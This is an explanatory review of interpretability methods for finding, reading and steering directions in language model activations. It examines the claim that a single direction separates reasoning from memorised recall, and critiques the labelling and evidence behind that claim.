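# Probes and steering directions for recall and reasoning in language models

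## How a direction in a model's activations is found, read and changed

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some properties of a text, such as its sentiment or the truth of a statement in it, correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. They can measure how far the activations lie along such a direction (probing), or shift the activations along it and see whether the output changes (steering).

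In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim that one direction separates questions a model answers by reasoning from questions it answers from memory, and that pushing the model's activations along it shifts the model between reasoning and recall. Most of the direct evidence on this claim comes from open models that are small by present standards, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

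### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so the vector h for one token after layer l is

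hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the attention module's update and mₗ is the MLP's. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities for the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer.

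A model produces one activation per token at each layer. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. A 50-token question therefore produces 1,400 activations in that model. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Most studies of recall and reasoning keep only the activation at the last token of the prompt. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its answer from that position.

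Researchers look for directions rather than individual numbers in the vector because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. An individual number therefore need not mean anything by itself. A direction is a weighted combination of all the numbers, and it keeps its meaning when its weights are rotated with the space.

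### Finding a direction

The search begins with a contrast set, two groups of inputs or answers meant to differ only in the property under study. Hong and colleagues used questions. One group holds questions that seem to need working out, such as a small sum with brackets, and the other holds questions that seem to need a stored fact, such as the capital of the United States. They ran the model on every question, saved the last-token activation at each layer, and averaged within each group. The mean-difference direction at a given layer is

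r = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average activation for the reasoning questions and μ₀ the average for the recall questions. This takes no training at all. It also takes in everything that differs on average between the groups: if the reasoning questions happen to be longer and to contain more digits, r is partly a direction for length and digits.

The other common method trains a linear probe, a classifier that works from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The logistic-regression probe turns that sum into a probability:

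p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h is the dot product, the sum of each number in h multiplied by the matching weight in w, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the other. The trained w is also a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this direction can separate the groups better than the mean difference can, because it is fitted to every training example rather than computed from only the two averages.

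The stability of a direction can depend on how it is fitted. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted directions on two halves of a set of test items and compared them by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean-difference directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. Directions from a ridge-regularised fit, which penalises large weights, had a cosine of only 0.29 and separated new items no better on average.

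### Reading a direction

Dividing r by its own length gives a unit vector u = r/‖r‖. The projection score of an activation is

s = (h − μ)·u

where μ is the average activation over the training examples. Nabi subtracts this average and Hong and colleagues do not. The choice shifts every score by the same amount and leaves their order alone.

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold, so it depends on where the researcher puts the threshold. A score can order two groups of equal size perfectly and still give 50% accuracy if the threshold lies above every example's score. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other. Suppose two reasoning questions score 3 and 1, and two recall questions score 2 and 0.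 The reasoning question scores higher in three of the four possible reasoning-recall pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Score distributions that overlap completely give 0.5, the same as guessing, and distributions with a gap between them give 1.0. The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains that a value below 0.5 means only that the score runs backwards. Flipping the score's sign changes a value of 0.1 to 0.9.

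### Changing a direction

Steering by addition replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αr

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Hong and colleagues add the vector at one layer, to all the tokens of a question, after tuning α on separate validation questions. The layers above then run on the altered activations.

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

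h′ = h − (h·u)u

The projection of h′ on u is zero. Both *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) take this ablation method from Arditi and colleagues (2024) and apply it at every layer and token position. If the component were removed at only one layer, later layers could write it back in.

Most of these methods were developed in 2023 and 2024. Li and colleagues (2023) used a method they called inference-time intervention, which shifts activations along mean differences to get more truthful answers. Zou and colleagues (2023) used extracted directions to control behaviour more generally. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) steered the Llama 2 models by adding contrast vectors.

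### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of a thousand. Class A averages (1, 1) and class B averages (−1, −1). Within each class, the two numbers are uncorrelated and both follow a bell curve. The first has variance 4 and the second has variance 1.

The mean difference, (2, 2), weights both axes equally, although the first is noisier. The best linear classifier puts more weight on the second axis by dividing each entry of the mean difference by the variance on that axis, which gives (2/4, 2/1) = (0.5, 2). The general rule is Σ⁻¹r, where r is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. This is the linear discriminant that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936, and *HalluTracer* (2026) uses it to weight probe scores in a language model. When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no linear score has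 a higher AUROC, according to *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026). Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds the same direction, given equal covariances and unlimited data.

The cosine between (2, 2) and (0.5, 2) is 5/(2.83 × 2.06) = 0.86, an angle of about 31 degrees. For bell-curve scores, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical testing, gives the AUROC in closed form:

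AUROC = Φ(gap / √(v₁ + v₀))

where gap is the distance between the two average scores, v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the scores in each class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scoring with (2, 2) gives a gap of 8 and a variance of 20 in each class, so the AUROC is Φ(8/√40), about 0.90. Scoring with (0.5, 2) gives a gap of 5 and a variance of 5, so it is Φ(5/√10), about 0.94. For reading, the classifier's direction wins.

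Adding half the mean difference to the activation (3, 1) moves it to (4, 2) and raises the classifier's score from 3.5 to 6. Ablating the mean-difference direction from the original activation removes the component (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). This lowers the score from 3.5 to −1.5, which is on class B's side of zero.

That is one point. Across all the points, ablating the mean difference moves both class averages to the origin and leaves the classes with identical distributions. Ablating the classifier's direction leaves the averages apart, and a new classifier could still tell the classes from each other fairly often:

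| Direction | Accuracy, threshold midway | AUROC | Best AUROC after ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (2, 2) | 81% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Best linear classifier (0.5, 2) | 87% | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The two directions also give different results when added to an activation. Adding (2, 2) to the average member of class B gives (1, 1), the average member of class A. Moving B's average along (0.5, 2) until its classifier score matches that of A's average gives about (−0.41, 1.35). A later layer that uses the first number would still receive a value more typical of class B.

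The example favors ablation because the origin lies midway between the classes. If every point is shifted by (10, 10), the class averages become (11, 11) and (9, 9). The mean difference is unchanged, but ablation now sends both averages to (0, 0), far from anything in either class. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this concern about real models and reports that ablation made one of them, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

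So the best direction for reading is not necessarily the best one for steering. Marks and Tegmark used true and false statements to test which direction a model uses. They fitted directions on sentences about cities, then pushed the model's activations along them while it judged Spanish–English translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In Llama-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. The mean difference did not always steer better. In the 70-billion-parameter model, logistic regression scored 0.55 and the mean difference 0.58, and logistic regression was better at making the model label true statements false (0.99 against 0.89).

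Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) report and explain a starker case in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted regression probes to predict a person's birth year from activations in Llama-2-7B. For each principal component (one of the uncorrelated axes of variation in the data), ordinary least squares sets the probe's weight to that component's covariance with the target divided by its variance. The same kind of division produced 0.5 and 2 above. When the variance is tiny, a small covariance, even one due to sampling noise, produces an enormous weight. Ridge regression limits the weight by adding a constant to the divisor.

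Researchers tested a direction by taking the model's activation for one person, replacing its component along that direction with the component from someone born in another decade, and checking whether the predicted decade changed to match. With the least-squares probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained directly on intervention outcomes.

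An ordinary check on held-out data would have caught the bad least-squares probe in Llama-2-7B, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new examples. The same check would have missed it in a toy transformer, where the least-squares probe predicted held-out cases far better than the ridge probe did, even though pushing activations along its direction had almost no effect. The result covers one language model and a numerical target, and Emneby and colleagues leave logistic probes to future work. They also chose the ridge penalty by its effect on the interventions, which isn't possible when a probe is trained only to classify.

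### What a positive answer requires

For a single direction to separate recall from reasoning, and to control which of them the model does, five things have to hold.

1. The labels pick out a real difference in how the model answers. A model may have memorised the answer to an arithmetic problem, and Nabi notes that it may reach the answer to a factual question by reasoning. In either case the label describes the question and misdescribes what the model did.

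2. The direction reads that difference. It might read a confound instead, a property such as topic or length that also differs between the groups. A high AUROC cannot rule this out, because a confound that is present in the test questions raises the AUROC as well.

3. Changing the direction changes the behaviour. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), ablation did nothing for directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710, although the weaker one had comfortably beaten a test against chance. Only a direction at 0.778 had an effect, a drop of 4.8 percentage points in how often the model flipped its answer. The change should also exceed that from a matched random control, the same intervention with a random direction of equal size.

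4. The direction works on new inputs, which is the first part of what researchers call transfer. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text and then tried them on true and false statements. The probes did well where true statements were also the likely ones, and worse than chance on some sets where the two came apart.

5. It works on other models, or on the same model after further training. A vector of 1,024 numbers does not even fit a model whose activations have 4,096, and two models of equal width need not share coordinates, so success across models usually means that the same recipe finds a working direction again. Further training keeps the width and starts from the same coordinates. There a researcher can compare the old direction with the new one by their cosine, and Nabi treats that comparison as separate from whether a fresh probe can still tell the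 groups apart.

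## What it means for a model to recall or to reason

Researchers use both "memorisation" and "reasoning" in several senses, and a direction that separates the two in one sense may not separate them in another. Hong and colleagues list several rival definitions of memorisation and adopt one, poor generalisation beyond familiar problems. Yet their recall group consists of questions that seem to need a stored fact, some of them sorted by GPT-4o's scores. A model that correctly names the capital of the United States however the question is worded is recalling a stored fact, but it does not meet the adopted definition of memorisation because it is not generalising poorly.

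### Senses of memorisation

In the strictest sense, recall is word-for-word reproduction. A researcher gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave models 64 tokens and compared the next 48 they generated with the original. The researchers chose the OLMo-2 models partly because anyone can inspect their training data.

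A model may reproduce a passage because its training data contains thousands of copies. To filter out such common text, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines counterfactual memorisation as the change in a model's predictions when a particular document is missing from its training data. A phone number on one web page could count as memorised in this sense, but a famous speech would not, because other copies would remain.

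Factual recall involves both memorisation and generalisation. Merullo and colleagues point out that "Paris is the capital of France" is memorised, since it is a specific piece of information, but also general, since it is not tied to particular sentences from training. This generality has limits. Berglund and colleagues (2024), whose work Nabi cites as a motive for the distinction, found that models trained on "A is B" frequently fail to infer "B is A". According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), factual question answering shows the strongest memorisation effect of the tasks that researchers have traced back to training data.

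Other researchers infer that a model has memorised a problem if it solves the original but fails a slightly altered version. Still others look for a stored association that overrides the prompt. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, using associations they had planted in training. Their definition covers only wrong answers, so it excludes correctly recalling a capital city.

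### Senses of reasoning

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, and it produces one token. Later layers can use what earlier layers computed, so a model can in principle compute an intermediate result and build on it without writing it out. The number of layers limits how many such steps can happen in one pass.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts, where both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. They argue that a single forward pass cannot do this in general, because some problems need more steps as they get longer and the pass has a fixed depth. A model can get around this limit by writing down partial results and reading them back. If this is right, the activation at the last prompt token, which Hong and colleagues use, comes too early to contain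 the reasoning and could at most show that the model is about to reason.

A written chain of thought is not proof of reasoning either. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models sometimes solved school maths problems with the whole written chain removed. They may have computed the answers internally or memorised them. The researchers tried to tell which by editing the questions. A model that reasons should change its answer when a small edit changes a question's meaning, and keep its answer when a paraphrase preserves the meaning. Success on altered problems is a third sense of reasoning, and the only one that doesn't require looking at the model's internals.

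### Four hard cases

A model could answer 7 × 8 by looking it up in something like a school multiplication table, or by computing it with a procedure that also works on new numbers. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) describes how to build either one into a model. Both methods output 56. Changing the problem to 7 × 9 does not distinguish them, because a full table contains that answer too. Removing one training document would probably not change the answer, so it is not counterfactually memorised. If the prompt defines × as addition and the model still answers 56, its training has overridden the prompt, but it may have calculated the 56.

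Real models may neither recall nor reason cleanly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers. For example, one subtraction neuron responds when the two numbers are identical and makes zero a more likely output. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), two Llama 2 models confidently predicted the first digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064 but not the last, which needs only 2 × 2. If they had memorised the whole answer, they would have produced both digits, and if they had used long multiplication, they would have found the last digit first.

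The question "In which country was the author of *Hamlet* born?" can be answered in two steps, by recalling that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and that he was born in England. Shakespeare connects the two facts and is called the bridge entity. Each step is recall, and joining them looks like reasoning, unless the model has stored the link from *Hamlet* to England directly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats whether models join the facts or recall the answer directly as an open question, and looks for the bridge entity in the activations.

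Joining facts seems to be a separate ability from recalling them. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with written reasoning turned off, correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions from memory, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, they got at least 94% right on chains of up to three steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which models retrieved the bridge entity, which links the two facts, but their later layers often did not use it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a model that could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, yet could not answer "What is the birthday of X's friend?" for people left out of its two-step training. Such questions require both retrieving facts and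 joining them, so neither "recall" nor "reasoning" fully describes them.

GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, contains one in which Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The total is 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. If the model saw this problem in training, a correct answer is weak evidence that it reasoned. If Seattle has 30 sheep instead, the total is 390. A model that still answers 260 has probably recalled the old answer.

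A model that answers 390 could have stored a shortcut, since the total is always 13 times Seattle's flock. If "twice" is changed to "three times", the shortcut gives the wrong answer. With 20 sheep in Seattle, the total is now 340, but the shortcut gives 260. What an altered problem can show therefore depends on which shortcuts would still give the right answer.

**A memorised method applied to new numbers.** One of the standard methods in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) splits 47 × 36 into 40 × 36 and 7 × 36. Someone who learned it at school recalls the method but still has to carry out the steps. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that prior practice matters too. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems may need to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by familiar pattern, which they call comprehension and place between recall and reasoning.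 The distinction is reasonable but hard to test with a probe, because two models could run the same computation and deserve different labels for their training histories.

### The logic-puzzle study

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to measure memorisation with altered problems. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. If Zoey instead says that Oliver is a knight, and Oliver's statement stays the same, both are knaves.

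The researchers wrote a program that makes such alterations and checks that the answer changes. Their memorisation score is

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 40 of those survive, the score is (90 − 40)/100 = 0.5.

Unreliable reasoning also produces a positive score. A model that solves every puzzle, original or altered, with the same probability p scores p(1 − p) on average, which is at most 0.25. A score well above 0.25 means the model solves the originals more often than the altered versions.

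Xie and colleagues tested 17 existing models. Apart from OpenAI's o1, none solved more than 70% of two-person puzzles or 11% of eight-person ones. They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, training them further on 1,000 puzzles for most puzzle sizes, with either the answers alone or worked steps as well.

The models memorised training puzzles. They came close to perfect accuracy on some of the easier training sets. Memorisation scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones, and reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, accuracy fell almost to zero. They suggest that this drop may have more to do with a general association between knights and honesty than with remembered puzzles.

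The models also got better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from nearly none. Random guessing would solve one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of that size, so the model could not have stored more than a tiny fraction of them.

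Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong. Most of those answers still gave some characters their correct roles, which makes the improvement less surprising. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when trained only on wrong answers to five-person puzzles.

Memorising does go together with generalising better, but the LiMem score needs a qualification. LiMem rises with accuracy on the training puzzles, so it can rise even while the share of solved puzzles that fail after alteration falls, as that share did in Llama3-8B during training. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 95% while that share falls from 80% to 55%, LiMem rises from 0.32 to 0.52. The model has then memorised more puzzles in total, but they make up a smaller share of the puzzles it solves.

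The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model as a whole either memorises or reasons, but a model may still look up some puzzles and work out others. To separate the two kinds of puzzle, Xie and colleagues labelled a solved training puzzle "reasoning" if the model also solved the altered version and "memorization" if it did not, then trained classifiers to predict the label. For Llama3-8B on three-person puzzles, activations gave an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.627 for surface features such as word counts and length. For GPT-4o-mini trained on worked steps, surface features alone reached 0.787. Activations therefore helped a little in Llama3-8B, but surface features of the text already partly predicted the label.

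### What failure on an altered problem shows

Later studies of fine-tuning found a sharper split between training methods. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different team, used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people, and its accuracy on eight-person puzzles rose from 1% to 67%. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy answers, relies heavily on memorisation and that reinforcement learning does not.

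The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar result from Chu and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to navigate with absolute directions and tested it with relative ones. Its per-step accuracy on the test was 80.8% before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation of such failures. It hypothesizes that training on one fixed prompt template ties particular words to particular actions, so the model stops following new instructions. Such a model could fail the altered task while still applying the old rules correctly.

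In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on what failure means. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions, then made ten versions with invented names, dates and numbers, keeping the structure of each question. All nine models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed. The average drop ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and the largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points.

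Only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the original answer, which should have happened often if the models had been reciting. Accuracy also fell on questions that only required finding a statement in the text, so unfamiliar names seem to make the whole task harder, not just the reasoning. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, was more accurate than the Instruct version on both kinds of text, but the gap between them was 2.38 points larger for the Think version.

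Failing an altered problem is therefore weak evidence of recall. Giving the original problem's answer to the altered version is much stronger evidence, and this was rare in the test.

### Two modes or a continuum

Hong and colleagues call reasoning and memorisation "two extremes on the spectrum", but they also write of a "memorization mode" that the model leaves when a feature activates. Steering would change how much the model relies on each process under the first description, but would switch the model from one to the other under the second.

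Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, argues that memorisation and generalisation are distinct modes, "not merely points on a continuum". His evidence is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then suddenly succeeds on those too much later in training. In his account, a memorising network keeps irrelevant details of each example, while a generalising one discards them and keeps what predicts the answer.

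Grokking is a change in a model's weights during training, though, and steering does not change the weights. Zhang therefore also needs to claim that a trained model contains both solutions and that each prompt directs it towards one of them. Nwadike and colleagues classify what appears after grokking as comprehension rather than reasoning.

Zhang's way of labelling prompts also favours finding two separate modes. He chose some prompts to elicit memory and others to elicit reasoning, sampled many answers to each, and kept the memory prompts with nearly identical answers and the reasoning prompts with varied ones. He discarded the unclear cases, which could have shown a continuum. His memory prompts include programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, because they often leak into training data, but Hong and colleagues treat the same benchmark as needing both memory and reasoning. Activations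 that still formed two clusters with the unclear cases included would be better evidence for separate modes.

Merullo and colleagues argue for a continuum. They estimated how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in different directions among its weights. On average, directions that many inputs share matter a great deal, and directions that serve only a few inputs matter little. The researchers removed the second kind from three layers of OLMo-2 7B and measured how much of its original accuracy remained:

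| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

The decline is fairly smooth, but the order doesn't fit well on a single axis from recall to reasoning. Maths falls closer to recitation than factual recall does, whereas Hong and colleagues put GSM8K in their reasoning group and factual questions in their recall group. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the arithmetic, or that exact calculation may need specialised weights that little else uses. If the second explanation is right, the edit measures specialisation more than memory.

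The edit could damage the model's arithmetic while leaving its method intact. On the sheep problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also affected some kinds of facts more than others. Accuracy on companies' chief executives, among the rarest facts tested, fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

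Some questions require both recall and reasoning, which is evidence that the two are not exclusive modes. A two-step question about known facts requires retrieving the facts and combining them within the same answer, and applying a familiar method to new numbers also requires both. These cases are better evidence than a smooth ranking of tasks, which could arise if each task mixed looked-up and worked-out answers in different proportions. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the architecture doesn't force the model to choose between recall and reasoning. A single direction could still track the balance between them, but moving along it would then shift that balance gradually rather than switch the model from one mode to the other.

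### Evidence that a model has switched

Higher accuracy after steering would not show a switch in any of these senses, since a model can also improve by recalling better or by following the answer format more closely. Each sense needs its own before-and-after comparison:

| Sense | Evidence of a switch from recall to reasoning, or back |
|---|---|
| Word-for-word reproduction | The model recites a training passage without steering and writes a different, coherent continuation with it. |
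| Counterfactual memorisation | Removing a training document changes the unsteered answer but not the steered one. This takes a second model trained without the document. |
| Factual recall | The model stops retrieving the answer and derives it from other facts. Merely losing the fact does not count. |
| Failure on altered problems | Steering closes the gap between original and altered problems by raising accuracy on the altered ones, as Hong and colleagues tried to do with maths problems. Fewer repeats of the old answer would strengthen the case. |
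| Stored association over prompt | When prompt and training conflict, the answer changes from the stored one to the one the prompt supports. |
| Computation in one forward pass | An intermediate result, such as the bridge entity, starts to affect the answer, and replacing it changes the answer to match. |
| Written chain of thought | The model starts to write steps that its answer depends on, so that changing a step changes the answer. Longer text is not enough. |

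## The claim that one direction separates reasoning from recall

Hong and colleagues hypothesised that a language model's residual stream has a direction which, when active, lets the model solve problems with rules that still work when the problem changes. They expected the model to do badly on variations of familiar problems when the direction is inactive. They call these directions linear reasoning features. Each layer of each model has its own, so the "single direction" in their title means one direction per layer.

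They compared activations in the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B, eight models in all, and steered the four base models. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests.

### How the questions got their labels

The questions came from five public collections, one of which they split in two:

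| Dataset | Contents | Group |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro-R | College-level multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o scored above 0.5 | Reasoning |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems in English | Reasoning |
| MGSM | GSM8K problems translated into ten languages | Reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro-M | College-level multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o scored at 0.5 or below | Recall |
| PopQA | Open questions about facts, such as who did what | Recall |
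| C-Eval-H | The humanities part of a Chinese exam collection | Recall |

GSM8K, MGSM, PopQA and C-Eval-H each went into one group whole. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, from law to engineering, with ten options each, and there GPT-4o decided question by question. Hong and colleagues asked it for a score between 0 and 1. Their prompt defines 1 as a question that strictly requires multi-step reasoning, such as calculations or deductions. It defines 0 as pure factual recall "or the inference of humanities knowledge". It then lists adjustments:

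- add 0.5 if the question contains numbers or percentages
- add 0.3 for each calculation step
- add 0.2 if it needs a unit conversion
- subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks

The total cannot go below 0 or above 1.

A number in the question adds 0.5 to its score, more than any single step of work adds. A question counts as reasoning only if it scores above 0.5, so a number alone is not enough, but a number and one calculation step score 0.8. One calculation step without a number scores 0.3, which counts as recall. A Knights and Knaves puzzle requires several deductions, but it contains no numbers or calculation, so the adjustments add nothing to its score.

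The definition of 0 also puts some questions in the recall group that need reasoning by the researchers' own account. One of the prompt's three worked examples is a legal question about whether the owner of an apartment building must pay for a neighbour's injuries. The example describes the question as requiring multi-step reasoning but still scores it 0.35, because it belongs to the humanities. The split is therefore closer to numerical calculation versus everything else than to reasoning versus recall.

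GPT-4o did not simply add up the adjustments, so it is unclear how much the number rule affected the labels. The adjustments are all multiples of 0.1, but its scores include 0.35, 0.85 and 0.95. It seems to have combined the rules with an overall assessment of the question. Scoring the same questions again without the number rule would show how many of them change groups.

The later study *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) also had GPT-4o score maths problems on a scale from memorisation to reasoning, but told it not to raise a score just because a problem contains numbers, since every problem in that collection does. It reserved high scores for problems that need a non-obvious construction, a case analysis or at least four linked deductions. A problem that only requires putting numbers into the quadratic formula had to score below 0.3. Under the adjustments used by Hong and colleagues,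 the same problem would score at least 0.8, which would put it in the opposite group.

The version published in July 2025 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* adds a human check that the March preprint lacks. Three of the researchers independently scored 100 of the MMLU-Pro questions with the same prompt. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.880 when they sorted questions into two classes and 0.676 with five. Their average scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.851. This is good evidence that people and GPT-4o apply the rubric in the same way. It doesn't show that the rubric measures reasoning, because the human raters, like GPT-4o, were told to add 0.5 for numbers, and they were on the team that wrote the rubric.

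### How cleanly the direction separates them

Hong and colleagues first applied principal component analysis to the last-token activations to find the axes along which they vary most. In a middle layer of each base model, the reasoning questions and the recall questions formed two groups that a straight line could separate. In LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, the two models for which they report the comparison, the axis of greatest variation was also close to the mean-difference direction.

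That second finding strengthens the case that the separation is real, because principal component analysis does not use the labels and so cannot have found the groups by overfitting to them. Nabi also found that one direction in the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B separated new examples of such questions almost perfectly. But the largest axis of variation in a pool of maths problems, trivia and exam questions could reflect almost any large difference between them, and the result does not show which one.

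They then measured the cosine between each question's activation and the direction at every layer. In all eight models, the cosines were mostly positive for reasoning questions and mostly negative for recall questions, especially in the middle layers. The pattern across layers was much the same before and after instruction tuning in every family except OLMo2. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction arises during pretraining. But similar patterns show only that the two groups of questions are about equally far apart in both versions, so the directions themselves could still differ.

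The paper treats zero as the boundary between reasoning and recall, but zero has no special meaning because the average activation isn't subtracted first. In practice, most reasoning questions fell above zero and most recall questions below it. This makes zero a usable dividing line, but a question just above it need not involve more reasoning than recall.

### What the correlations add

If the balance between recall and reasoning varies by degree, questions with higher GPT-4o scores should lie further along the direction. For MMLU-Pro questions, the Spearman correlation between the score and the projection was 0.840 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 in Mistral-7B, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Hong and colleagues describe the projections as rising progressively with the score, and conclude that questions near the boundary probably need both memory and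 reasoning.

Correlations this high can arise without any gradual rise. Suppose that half the questions are in each group and that the direction puts every reasoning question above every recall question, but orders the questions within each group at random. Spread the ranks evenly from 0 to 1. Their variance is 1/12. The average ranks of the two groups are 1/4 and 3/4, and the variance between those averages is 1/16. If no two questions have the same score, the correlation is the ratio of these variances:

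ρ = (1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75

Tied scores raise this correlation. If every question in a group had the same score, the correlation would be √0.75, or about 0.87. GPT-4o's scores took only 12 different values in the comparison, so there were many ties. Both reported correlations fall between 0.75 and 0.87.

The correlations could therefore come from a clean split into two groups, which were defined by cutting the score at 0.5. The p-values reported with the correlations imply a sample of about 600 questions, none of which scored exactly 0.5, the value the researchers set aside for questions involving both recall and reasoning. A correlation within each group would be better evidence of a gradient. If a question scored 1.0 usually lay further along the direction than one scored 0.6, the direction would track more than group membership.

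Even a correlation within the groups might be due to numbers and calculation, because the rubric adds points for both. A direction that only detected numerals could match the reported figures if most questions in the reasoning group contained numerals and few in the recall group did.

### The evidence against a surface explanation

Hong and colleagues gave several reasons to think their direction does not reflect superficial wording. It separates reasoning from recall in both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It groups German maths problems with English ones, and Chinese questions about history with English questions about pop culture and physics terms. Within MMLU-Pro, questions from subjects as different as physics and history fall on the same side if both need a lot of reasoning.

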